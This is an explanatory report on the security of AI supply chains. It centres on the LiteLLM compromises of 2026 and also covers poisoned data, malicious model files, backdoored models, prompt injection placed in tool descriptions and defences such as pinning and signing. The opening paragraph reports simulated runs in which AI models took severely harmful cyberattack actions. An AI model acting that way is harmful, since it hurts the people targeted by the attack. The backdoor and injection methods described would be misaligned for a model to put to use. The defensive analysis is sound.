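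In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were still willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but criminals will give that instruction. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A criminal would get the same persistence from a comparable model without safeguards, which the Commission expects to become easier as freely available models catch up with the leading ones.

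### Cryptography

Encryption protects the CVs sent to the model company, and digital signatures let the software company check that an update comes from its supplier. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, and AI has begun to find faster methods for some of them. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its models had found for certain problems related to those behind the newest encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises companies to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST, which issues the standards, said in December that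 it remained confident in them. Separate, unpublished discoveries concern cryptography now in use. According to the news site The Record, they led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

### Whether defenders are keeping up

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and to write machine-checked proofs about their software. Such a proof shows that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows it only for the inputs someone tried. A small checking program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Earlier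 work of this kind was so slow that verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A proof covers only the property someone has written down. Some of the new proofs show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. Such a proof would not have caught the LiteLLM flaw, because the server didn't crash and its database carried out a valid command. Programmers could also state and prove a rule against SQL injection, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact rule for a language model that has to read a CV and ignore any instructions in it.

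Once a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs just one user who hasn't. In its action plan of July 2026, the Commission judges that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to help repair them, and that this gives attackers a structural advantage. Its proposals include a "Grand Challenge", a competition to develop an AI system that helps with repairs from beginning to end. It also wants a first trial, by the end of 2026, of a scheme that matches open-source projects with sponsors who can lend them skilled people or AI tools. The trial focuses on components relevant to critical infrastructure, so the maintainers of a gateway used mostly by recruitment software might not qualify.

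Much of the EU's AI cybersecurity plan depends on cooperation from others. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations, with the EU relying on negotiated access to American models. One of the main measures is a blueprint for how AI companies should give European organisations access to their most capable models for security work, but it places no new obligations on those companies. The plan also includes an EU centre for evaluating models, but not until 2027.

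The evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage for now, though it is weaker than the headlines imply. Prevented attacks seldom make the news, and several of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell protection. The best-documented cases also depended on delays and permissions that defenders could have dealt with without AI. LiteLLM's users had a corrected version a week before the first recorded attack. Segal points out that Binance's engineer could have run the interviewers' coding test at no cost on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards.

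## Which outside components do AI systems rely on, and how have they been compromised?

Most of the ranking tool consists of third-party components, meaning data, models, software, services or hardware that the provider did not make. An attacker can therefore reach the tool by compromising one of its suppliers, which is called a supply-chain attack. One of the best-documented targets of 2026 is LiteLLM, the gateway whose database flaw attackers exploited in April. Attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM under its own name in March and October that year.

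### Data and labels

The software company has to trust that the broker's 20,000 applications are genuine, that recruiters gave the verdicts, and that nobody changed the files in transit. It can't confirm this by reading the files, because an altered application can look like any other. Souly and colleagues found that a large data set gives little protection against poisoning.

Many developers also hire labelling services, which pay people to sort, rate or correct training examples. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these services, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents covered work for customers such as Meta, Google and xAI. Outsiders could edit some of them, though nobody has shown that any did. Workers use labelling guides to decide which answers to reward, so a person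 who rewrites a guide could influence a model without editing the training data.

### Model weights and the files that hold them

A provider that downloads a model's weights trusts what the publisher says about how it trained them, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights. The provider also trusts that the model's name still leads to the same publisher. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that it can lead to someone else. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. After some publishers deleted their accounts, the researchers could register the old account names and put their own models at the old addresses. Any program that still fetched one of the original models by name would then have downloaded the researchers' model instead. They demonstrated the problem on Google's and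 Microsoft's cloud services for AI, which offered models from Hugging Face.

A model file can be dangerous even if the weights are sound. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's contents. Those instructions can call any function, so a program that loads the file may also run an attacker's commands. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

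Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious pickle files, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that the scanner had missed. Their makers had used an unusual form of compression and deliberately broken the files partway through. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious code at the beginning ran before Python reached the damage and reported an error.

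Such files are uncommon but not rare enough to ignore. By April 2025 the scanning company Protect AI, working with Hugging Face, had examined 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. It reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or roughly 3.7% of the repositories. "Suspicious" covers a lot of harmless code, so the share of malicious models must be much lower. The ranking tool avoids this danger because its language model stays on the model company's servers. The software company would face it if it ran an open model itself to save money.

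### Software libraries

A library normally has the same permissions as the program that uses it. The ranking tool's document converter only needs to read CVs, but it can also read the access keys and the database password unless the software company isolates it. Most libraries rely on other libraries, which the software company did not choose and may not know about.

In May 2026 attackers compromised mistralai, the Python package that programs use to call the French company Mistral AI's models. According to LiteLLM's summary for its users, the security company Aikido discovered the attack on 11 May. It was part of a campaign that published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. The malicious code in mistralai 2.4.6 ran as soon as a program imported the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because its maintainers had written their own code for calling Mistral's models.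 In November 2026 attackers also compromised Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### Gateways

A gateway handles every request and answer, as well as the access keys. Someone who controls the ranking tool's gateway could, without any prompt injection, read every CV, use the fine-tuned model at the software company's expense, or change an applicant's score on its way back from the model.

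LiteLLM is an attractive target because many companies use it. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, but the figure comes from the security company's own data, which may describe its customers better than companies in general. Trend Micro, which also sells security software, says gateways like LiteLLM are valuable to attackers because they hold model keys and cloud credentials in one place.

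*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all. The Wiz researchers then used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to look for flaws in LiteLLM's code. One flaw let an attacker open a valid session with an arbitrary token, and the researchers confirmed that it worked on hundreds of public gateways. Another let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine, which an attacker could use to steal the machine's credentials for the rest of the company's cloud.

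Keys can also leak from a gateway without an attack. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that one type of custom filter had caused its gateway to log complete request headers, including access keys. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the connected monitoring system could read the keys.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers hired auditors and began paying outsiders to report flaws. Closer scrutiny finds more flaws, so LiteLLM's long list in 2026 doesn't prove that its code is worse than its rivals'.

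### Agent tools and plug-ins

AI agents often use tools written by third parties. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call outside tools. The agent's provider trusts both a tool's code and its description, because the description is part of the model's input and affects when it calls the tool. An attacker can therefore put a prompt injection in the description.

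In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email through the service Postmark, had begun to copy every message to an address its author controlled. The company behind Postmark had not made the package. Fifteen earlier versions had sent emails without copying them, and the change took a single line of code. If the recruitment agent had used this package, the author would have received every invitation and rejection, while the recruiter would have seen emails going out as usual.

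Flaws in the standard's own software can spread too. In April 2026 the security company OX warned that Anthropic's MCP toolkit for developers would run any command it was given when starting a local tool. LiteLLM's gateway had the same weakness because it included this toolkit, which LiteLLM's customers might never have heard of. An attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to reach the flaw in the gateway.

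### Hosted models

When the software company uses a hosted model, it never has the weights. It trusts the model company to run the model it advertises, announce changes, protect the CVs it receives and delete them when promised. The software company can send test questions and compare the answers over time, but it can't inspect the model company's servers.

Companies that provide AI models also rely on outside suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used, and exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's models through their own software. According to OpenAI, the stolen data did not include requests, answers or access keys. Attackers could still use it to send those customers convincing fake emails.

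### Cloud services and hardware

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine and promise to keep them isolated from each other. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A customer could use a three-line configuration file to escape the isolation and take over the machine, gaining access to other customers' data and models. Nvidia fixed the flaw.

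Hardware can also be attacked, and it is harder to repair than software. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that a program could alter another program's data on an Nvidia A6000 processor by repeatedly reading certain rows of its memory, which causes an electrical disturbance that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Flipping one particular bit of a 16-bit weight can multiply it by 65,536 (2^16), turning 0.1 into about 6,554. In their experiments, one such flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker must share the processor with the victim, and the chip's error correction can prevent the attack, though it slows the chip. The attack is therefore much less likely than a bad software update, but a provider that rents processors has to trust the cloud company to have protected against it.

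### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's first compromise began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's maintainers ran it as part of their automated build process. According to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds. On the code-hosting site GitHub, such labels can be moved to different code, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its label could get malicious code instead.

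On 24 March, attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, apparently without using the project's release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces these releases to an access token exposed through Trivy, a scanner. Build systems need credentials, and a scanner that runs inside one can often read them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), last revised while the investigation was still open, reports only that the maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy.

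Both versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained a program that looked for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. In 1.82.7, the program was in the gateway server's code and ran only if something imported that code. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the second version only had to be installed. It included a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts. Such files normally list folders, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import".

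The maintainers said the malicious LiteLLM packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI's figure is more convincing because it runs the download service and published its account later. The download numbers also fit it better. LiteLLM usually has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, well short of 119,000. In 152 minutes they would have about 258,000, and the malicious versions would account for 46% of them.

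PyPI found that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Many of these were probably automated builds, where nobody was watching for a new version number. Some companies received LiteLLM without asking for it, because another package they used, such as an agent toolkit, depended on it.

The compromise did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image used fixed versions of its components. A Docker image is a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs.

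### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers built a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. In October, an attacker used that process to build, sign and publish a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' final account, which corrects some of their statements from the day of the attack.

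The first mistake happened on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was added to one of the organisation's public repositories. The key gave access to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to code. The maintainers quickly noticed and overwrote the file. They also listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. Overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't reliably erase the earlier version, and anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it.

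An attacker did so 136 days later. The agents needed a GitHub token, a kind of access key, to propose their changes. Someone had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of the GitHub organisation instead of creating an account with few permissions for the agents. The attacker took this token and got owner-level access to every repository. The token had been issued after the owner's two-step login, so GitHub did not ask for the second step again, even for sensitive changes.

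With this access the attacker added small programs to internal repositories, had the build system run them, and collected the secrets available there, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later. Wang also describes how the attacker searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

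The attacker then waited eleven days. The table combines the two accounts, with all times in UTC.

| 21 October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker changes the release process so that it takes its code from "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI" |
| 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
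| Shortly before 13:00 | The maintainers learn of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The maintainers finish removing the Docker images |

The attacker first tried to get the change to the release process approved in the ordinary way, but failed because a safeguard let only a few people approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, which was more likely to attract attention.

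A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The maintainers had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so the attack probably didn't depend on the change, though the change made it less conspicuous.

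The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes and the Docker images for about two and a half hours. The maintainers had to wake the people with access to the Docker account because it was before dawn in California. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but this time it was infected, including under the labels "latest" and "main-stable", which many installations follow automatically.

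In March, the attackers had bypassed the release process, so strengthening it was a sensible response. But a stronger process couldn't help much once somebody had the owner's authority over it. The signature on version 1.107.0 was genuine because LiteLLM's own system had produced the release, so a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), drawing on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reports that the malware took cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools and the model keys stored in the gateway's database. On a cloud machine, it also requested the temporary credentials that the cloud company's internal service issues to programs on that machine. It used the same .pth method as one of the March versions, so it ran whenever any Python program started. It installed a backdoor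 that would let the attacker return.

If the software company had installed this version, the attacker could have stolen the key for its fine-tuned model and the password for its database of CVs. Both would still have worked after the company removed the package. LiteLLM advised affected users to change every password and key that their computer could access.

### What is known about the victims

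Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This count can overstate the number of victims, because a company whose automated builds fetch the package 50 times in an hour adds 50 downloads, and security companies download packages to inspect them. It can also understate how far the package spread, because a company can download it once and copy it to hundreds of servers, and the PyPI count leaves out the Docker images.

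Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was using stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to check which AI models each account could reach. This fits LLMjacking, a crime in which thieves run AI models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. When Martin wrote on 26 October, five days after the attack, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release. This is only weak evidence that the damage was small, because little time had passed and companies have little reason to volunteer such news.

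Estimates of the damage from the March releases of LiteLLM are also imprecise. In *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build processes. Exposed credentials are not necessarily stolen or used. Datadog Security Labs nevertheless advised companies to assume that every machine that had installed the March versions had lost all its credentials. This is prudent because copying a credential leaves the original unchanged, so a theft can go unnoticed.

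The two attackers may have wanted different things. Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM through tools that all kinds of programmers use. The October attacker looked for model keys inside LiteLLM's own systems, then tested stolen accounts for access to models. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

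### How exposure adds up

Suppose a system has n components, and attackers compromise each of them in a given year with probability p. Each one stays clean with probability 1 − p. If the components are independent, all of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 200 components has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%. Over five years it rises to 63%. Two hundred is a plausible number for a tool like the one in the example, counting the libraries that its own libraries use. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.01% the yearly chance is 2%, and with 1% it is 87%.

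The formula shows that many small risks can add up to a large one, but real components are not independent. Several may rely on the same maintainer, build service or scanner. Suppose the 200 components fall into ten groups of 20, and all the components in a group are compromised together, with a probability of 0.1% a year. The chance of any compromise in a year is then only 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, but a compromise gives the provider 20 compromised components at once. The average number of compromised components per year is 0.2 whether the components are independent or grouped. Shared causes therefore make compromises rarer but much worse, and a provider that has planned to replace one library may be unable to replace 20.

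Attackers can also use one compromise to make others. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects, like the one an Anthropic model uploaded during a test. In the March campaign, the attackers instead put malware into packages that people already used. The malware collected the credentials of programmers who installed them, which the attackers could use to tamper with more packages. Datadog traced the campaign through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal repositories and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, whose malicious versions stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

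This kind of spread raises p, the yearly probability that a given component is compromised. If each compromise causes an average of 0.5 further compromises, one original attack produces 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 compromises in total, and p doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the extra victims are scattered across many unrelated projects, the chance that at least one of a provider's 200 components is compromised in a given year rises from 18% to 33%.

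The probabilities are also unequal, because attackers prefer components that hold many keys or have many users. LiteLLM was compromised twice in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a yearly probability of 0.1%. If the gateway's yearly probability is 10% and the other 199 components stay at 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999^199, or 26%. The gateway then accounts for just over a third of the expected number of compromises.

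However, a compromised component doesn't always reach the provider. If the software company's build system fetches the newest LiteLLM once a week, at a random time, it has about a 1% chance of getting a malicious version that is available for 1 hour and 43 minutes. If it fetches every hour, it is certain to get that version. How often a system fetches new code can therefore matter as much as the number of components it has.

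Counting the tool's components would also miss some of the risk. Trivy and the Agent Platform whose key leaked in May belonged to the systems that LiteLLM's maintainers used to produce their software, not to LiteLLM itself. A customer who examined every file in the package would not have seen those systems.

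## How can a provider check and contain outside components?

A provider can check where a component came from and whether it has changed, but no check can prove it is safe. The software company in the example therefore also has to limit what a malicious component could do. The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 test both kinds of measure well, because the attackers bypassed the official release process in March and took it over in October.

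### Fixing exact versions

Pinning means telling the build system to install one exact version of a component instead of the newest one. The strictest form uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, the usual choice, changing one byte gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded hash.

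A matching hash proves that the file is the same one somebody recorded earlier, but that file may already have been malicious. A version label is weaker evidence, because anyone with the publisher's access can often move it to different contents.

Pinning worked in both compromises. In March it protected users of LiteLLM's official image. In October, users who had pinned an older package or image were safe. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, explains that the October attack affected people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without a fixed version while the malware was available, and anyone who ran the infected Docker images, which were labelled "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" as well as with the new version number. Pinning might also have prevented the March attack, because LiteLLM's build process installed the compromised Trivy scanner without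 a fixed version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

Version pins have to cover indirect components too. A company that pinned its agent toolkit, but not the libraries the toolkit uses, could still have received a malicious version of LiteLLM.

### Waiting or patching

A provider can also refuse any version released less than, say, three days ago. This rule would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It works only if someone notices the malicious code during the wait. Security companies inspect new packages as they appear, so the code can be caught before other companies become victims. But the malicious version of postmark-mcp, the email tool that copied messages to its author, was available for about a week before a security company exposed it, so a three-day wait would have been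 too short.

Both measures can leave a provider with known flaws. After the March compromise, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, and published hashes for 20 PyPI releases that it had audited and marked as clean. Eight of those 20 contained the SQL injection flaw that attackers exploited in April, which LiteLLM says affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.0, the first from the rebuilt release process, also contained the flaw. The audit had looked for signs of the malware and compared each package with its source code, but it had not searched for ordinary bugs.

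A company could have waited a few days before updating and still patched in time. LiteLLM released the fix on Sunday 19 April, and Sysdig recorded the first attack the following Sunday. A company that waited three days from the release would have updated on Wednesday, four days before the attack. If it had counted from Friday, when GitHub's global database listed the warning, it would have updated on Monday, a day late. The wait should therefore run from the release date, and someone has to watch for releases as well as warnings.

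On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install LiteLLM's latest fixes immediately, but six days later the newest version was malicious. A company that manually installed the fixed version and pinned it would have been safe on both dates, whereas one that responded by switching on automatic updates would not have been.

LiteLLM (2026) explained on 27 October that publishing a fix can give attackers with AI agents "an immediate blueprint" for exploiting the flaw before users upgrade. To shorten this dangerous period, its maintainers now release fixes for the most severe flaws first through a private registry, which opened on 12 November, and make them public later. This helps organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else remains exposed without knowing it. An attacker inside a participating organisation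 could also study the fix early.

For the ranking tool, a three-day wait is a sensible default, with an exception for flaws that strangers can exploit over the internet. A person should approve each exception, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The company also can't stay on one version for long. LiteLLM publishes minor versions roughly weekly, and since June it has focused its support on the four most recent stable lines, so each may be supported for little more than a month. In November it began piloting a version with longer support.

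### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It makes the components searchable but doesn't show whether they are safe. On 21 October, a company with a current SBOM for each server could have found every copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0 in minutes, including copies installed as a dependency of another package. The list would not have covered LiteLLM's own build tools, such as Trivy.

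SBOMs are often wrong. In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators, including Trivy, on 7,876 open-source projects and found that they often disagreed about the components. One reason is that many generators read the project's configuration files, which may give only a range of acceptable versions. A list made from the installed program is more reliable. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed that every SBOM should include each component's hash and the stage at which the list was generated. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a lower minimum. It requires only the top-level components, so a compliant list could omit a copy of LiteLLM that another package installed.

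An AI bill of materials lists models and data sets as well as software. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for them, and in 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for SBOMs for AI. The software company could record the language model's exact version and a hash of the broker's 20,000 applications. It could use the hash to detect any later change to the files, but not to check whether the recruiters' verdicts were genuine. For the language model's training data, the company could only copy what the model company chose to disclose.

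### Provenance and signatures

A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the secret key signed that exact file. Build provenance is a signed record of how a build system produced the file, including which process ran and usually which source code it started from.

LiteLLM's maintainers introduced both after March and expected provenance to let users "independently verify that a release came from us". The March packages would have failed such a check, because the attackers uploaded them outside the release process. Penligent, a security vendor, lists other changes from that time, including Docker release labels that nobody can move to a different image and Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI gives a named build process a token that works for a few minutes, so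 there is no permanent publishing token to steal. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* also describes a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner could not reach the publishing credentials.

None of these changes could stop the October attacker, who had the GitHub owner's token. According to Wang's account, that one token could switch off the other controls. LiteLLM had said in its first statement that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls", but the word "independent" is hard to defend if one token could disable the rest. The malicious release also carried a valid signature, so a signature check gave no protection.

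The maintainers replaced the image-signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key in November, so there is one less secret to steal. Each signature now comes with a short-lived certificate that names the build process. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* for a version of 4 December accepts signatures from the release process in the project-releaser repository. But the October attacker changed the project's releaser repository itself, so a repeat of that attack would probably pass the new check too. Cancelling leaked keys and limiting what each token can do would do more to prevent a repeat.

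Comparing the package with its public source code is a stronger check. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, warns about packages that don't match their source, and Arthur, an AI monitoring company, says Mozilla.ai recommends this comparison. In March the malicious program was in the package but not in the repository. In October the code came from the attacker's look-alike repository, so a comparison with the real one should also have revealed it. The method fails if an attacker changes the real source code. It also takes a lot of work for compiled programs, because the checker has to rebuild them and get identical files. LiteLLM's maintainers are moving much of their code to Rust, a compiled language.

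Adoption of signing is still limited. PyPI reported that 17% of uploads in 2025 came with an attestation, a signed statement of the file's origin. Signing AI models is a newer practice. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. This makes later changes to the files detectable, but it doesn't detect a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor would be part of the signed weights.

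### Scanning files and testing models

Loading weights stored in the safetensors format doesn't run an attacker's commands. However, some models come with separate Python code that the loading program runs if the user allows it, and no file format affects how the model behaves.

A malware scanner can miss malicious code, so a clean result doesn't prove that a component is safe. A review can also miss malware by looking in the wrong place. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the October malware ran without any program importing LiteLLM, so a reviewer who examined only the functions that the ranking tool calls would have missed it. A quick check for unexpected .pth files, which Python reads when it starts, would have helped. Scanners also need access to what they scan, which is a risk if an attacker controls the scanner, as happened in the March attack.

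Tests for backdoors have a more basic limit, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, better test questions can't always reveal a backdoor. In their construction, the altered model checks whether its input contains a hidden digital signature and, if so, changes its answer. Finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature.

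Real attackers may use much simpler backdoors, which researchers can sometimes find. In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that gets a language model to repeat memorised training data and searches that data for possible triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, so the software company couldn't use it on a hosted model.

### Questionnaires and audits

A questionnaire shows what a supplier is willing to put in writing. In an audit, an outsider examines the supplier's systems, usually a selection of them over a set period. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's chosen controls worked during that period. LiteLLM announced an updated report of this type on 8 September 2026. The master key that had leaked in May still worked then, and the attacker used it 32 days after the announcement. The auditor may not have made a mistake,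 since an experimental system can easily fall outside an audit's scope.

Asking a supplier narrow questions is more useful than requesting a certificate. The software company could ask how quickly the supplier cancels exposed keys, and whether any one account can change the release process alone. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) gives an example of what such questions might uncover. Zeabur, a hosting company, had administrator tokens that never expired and that it had not changed since January 2024. It missed them when it replaced its credentials after a breach in August. In October, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings.

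Only 14% of businesses in the UK government's 2025 breaches survey reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 7% looked at their wider supply chain.

### What a hosted model hides

A software company that uses a hosted model has no file to hash or scan, and it usually learns little about the training data. AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scoring of their disclosures, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the weakest areas.

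The model can also change without notice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that the answers from 11 had a different statistical distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. Possible causes include compression to save money and errors in the service's software. Changes can be accidental even at the company that made the model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks, and that one of them had misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

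The software company can choose a dated version of the model, if the model company offers one, and repeat a fixed test every week. Suppose it scores the same 200 CVs each time, and a CV's score normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two weekly averages then has a standard error of

4 × √(2/200) = 0.4 points

A shift of 1.2 points would be three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The company should also compare scores for different groups of applicants, because a rise for one group and a fall for another can leave the average unchanged. This test can detect a general change in the model, but it can't identify the cause or find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

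### Limiting what a bad component can do

Credentials are the first thing to restrict. The ranking tool's gateway needs a key that can call one fine-tuned model, with a spending limit. The document converter needs no keys. LiteLLM's agent system only had to propose code changes, but its token could alter every repository. An expiry date would also have helped. With a 90-day life, the master key leaked in May would have stopped working in August, before the attacker used it.

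Short-lived credentials protect less while malware is still running on a machine, because it can request new ones when the old ones expire. The October malware requested temporary cloud credentials. The machine should therefore have few permissions in the company's cloud. The same precaution would limit the damage from the gateway flaws that Shriki described.

Isolation separates components that don't need access to each other. The software company could run the converter in a container with no network connection, pass it one CV at a time and take back only text. It should also build its software on a machine that holds no customer data, since just installing a package can run malicious code.

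Outbound network limits restrict where a program can send data. The gateway needs to reach little besides the model company and the tool's own database. In both compromises, the malware sent stolen credentials to an address that resembled LiteLLM's, and a list of permitted addresses would have blocked that transfer. An attacker can get around such a list by sending data through a permitted service. The list also would not stop a malicious gateway from changing an applicant's score, because the altered answer travels over a connection that the tool needs.

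### Cancelling keys

When prevention fails, the provider has to cancel stolen credentials before someone uses them. The October attacker was testing stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the release. If the software company has 30 credentials and replacing each by hand takes ten minutes, the job takes five hours, even if someone starts at once. A script and an up-to-date list of credentials could reduce this to minutes.

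The list has to include copies held by suppliers. Heaton counts six suppliers that disclosed leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October, including LiteLLM and the hosting platform Railway. Railway told all its customers to replace every key and password stored in their settings. It believes the attack was part of a series aimed at reaching AI companies' keys through hosting platforms.

The order of recovery steps also matters. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that both the credential stealer and the backdoor ran every time Python started. A company that replaced its passwords on an infected machine could therefore have the new ones stolen too. It should first disconnect the infected machine, then create new credentials from a clean machine and rebuild the infected one from scratch.

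The table shows how the main measures would have worked if the ranking tool had used LiteLLM and already had an older, clean version installed.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with hash | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| Three-day wait | Keeps the malware out | Keeps the malware out |
| SBOM | Helps find affected machines | Helps find affected machines |
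| Signature or provenance | Would have exposed the packages, but LiteLLM did not offer it yet | Signature valid, so no protection |
| Comparison with the real source code | Reveals the added program | Should reveal the replaced code |
| Supplier's audit report | No warning | No warning |
| Narrow credentials | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
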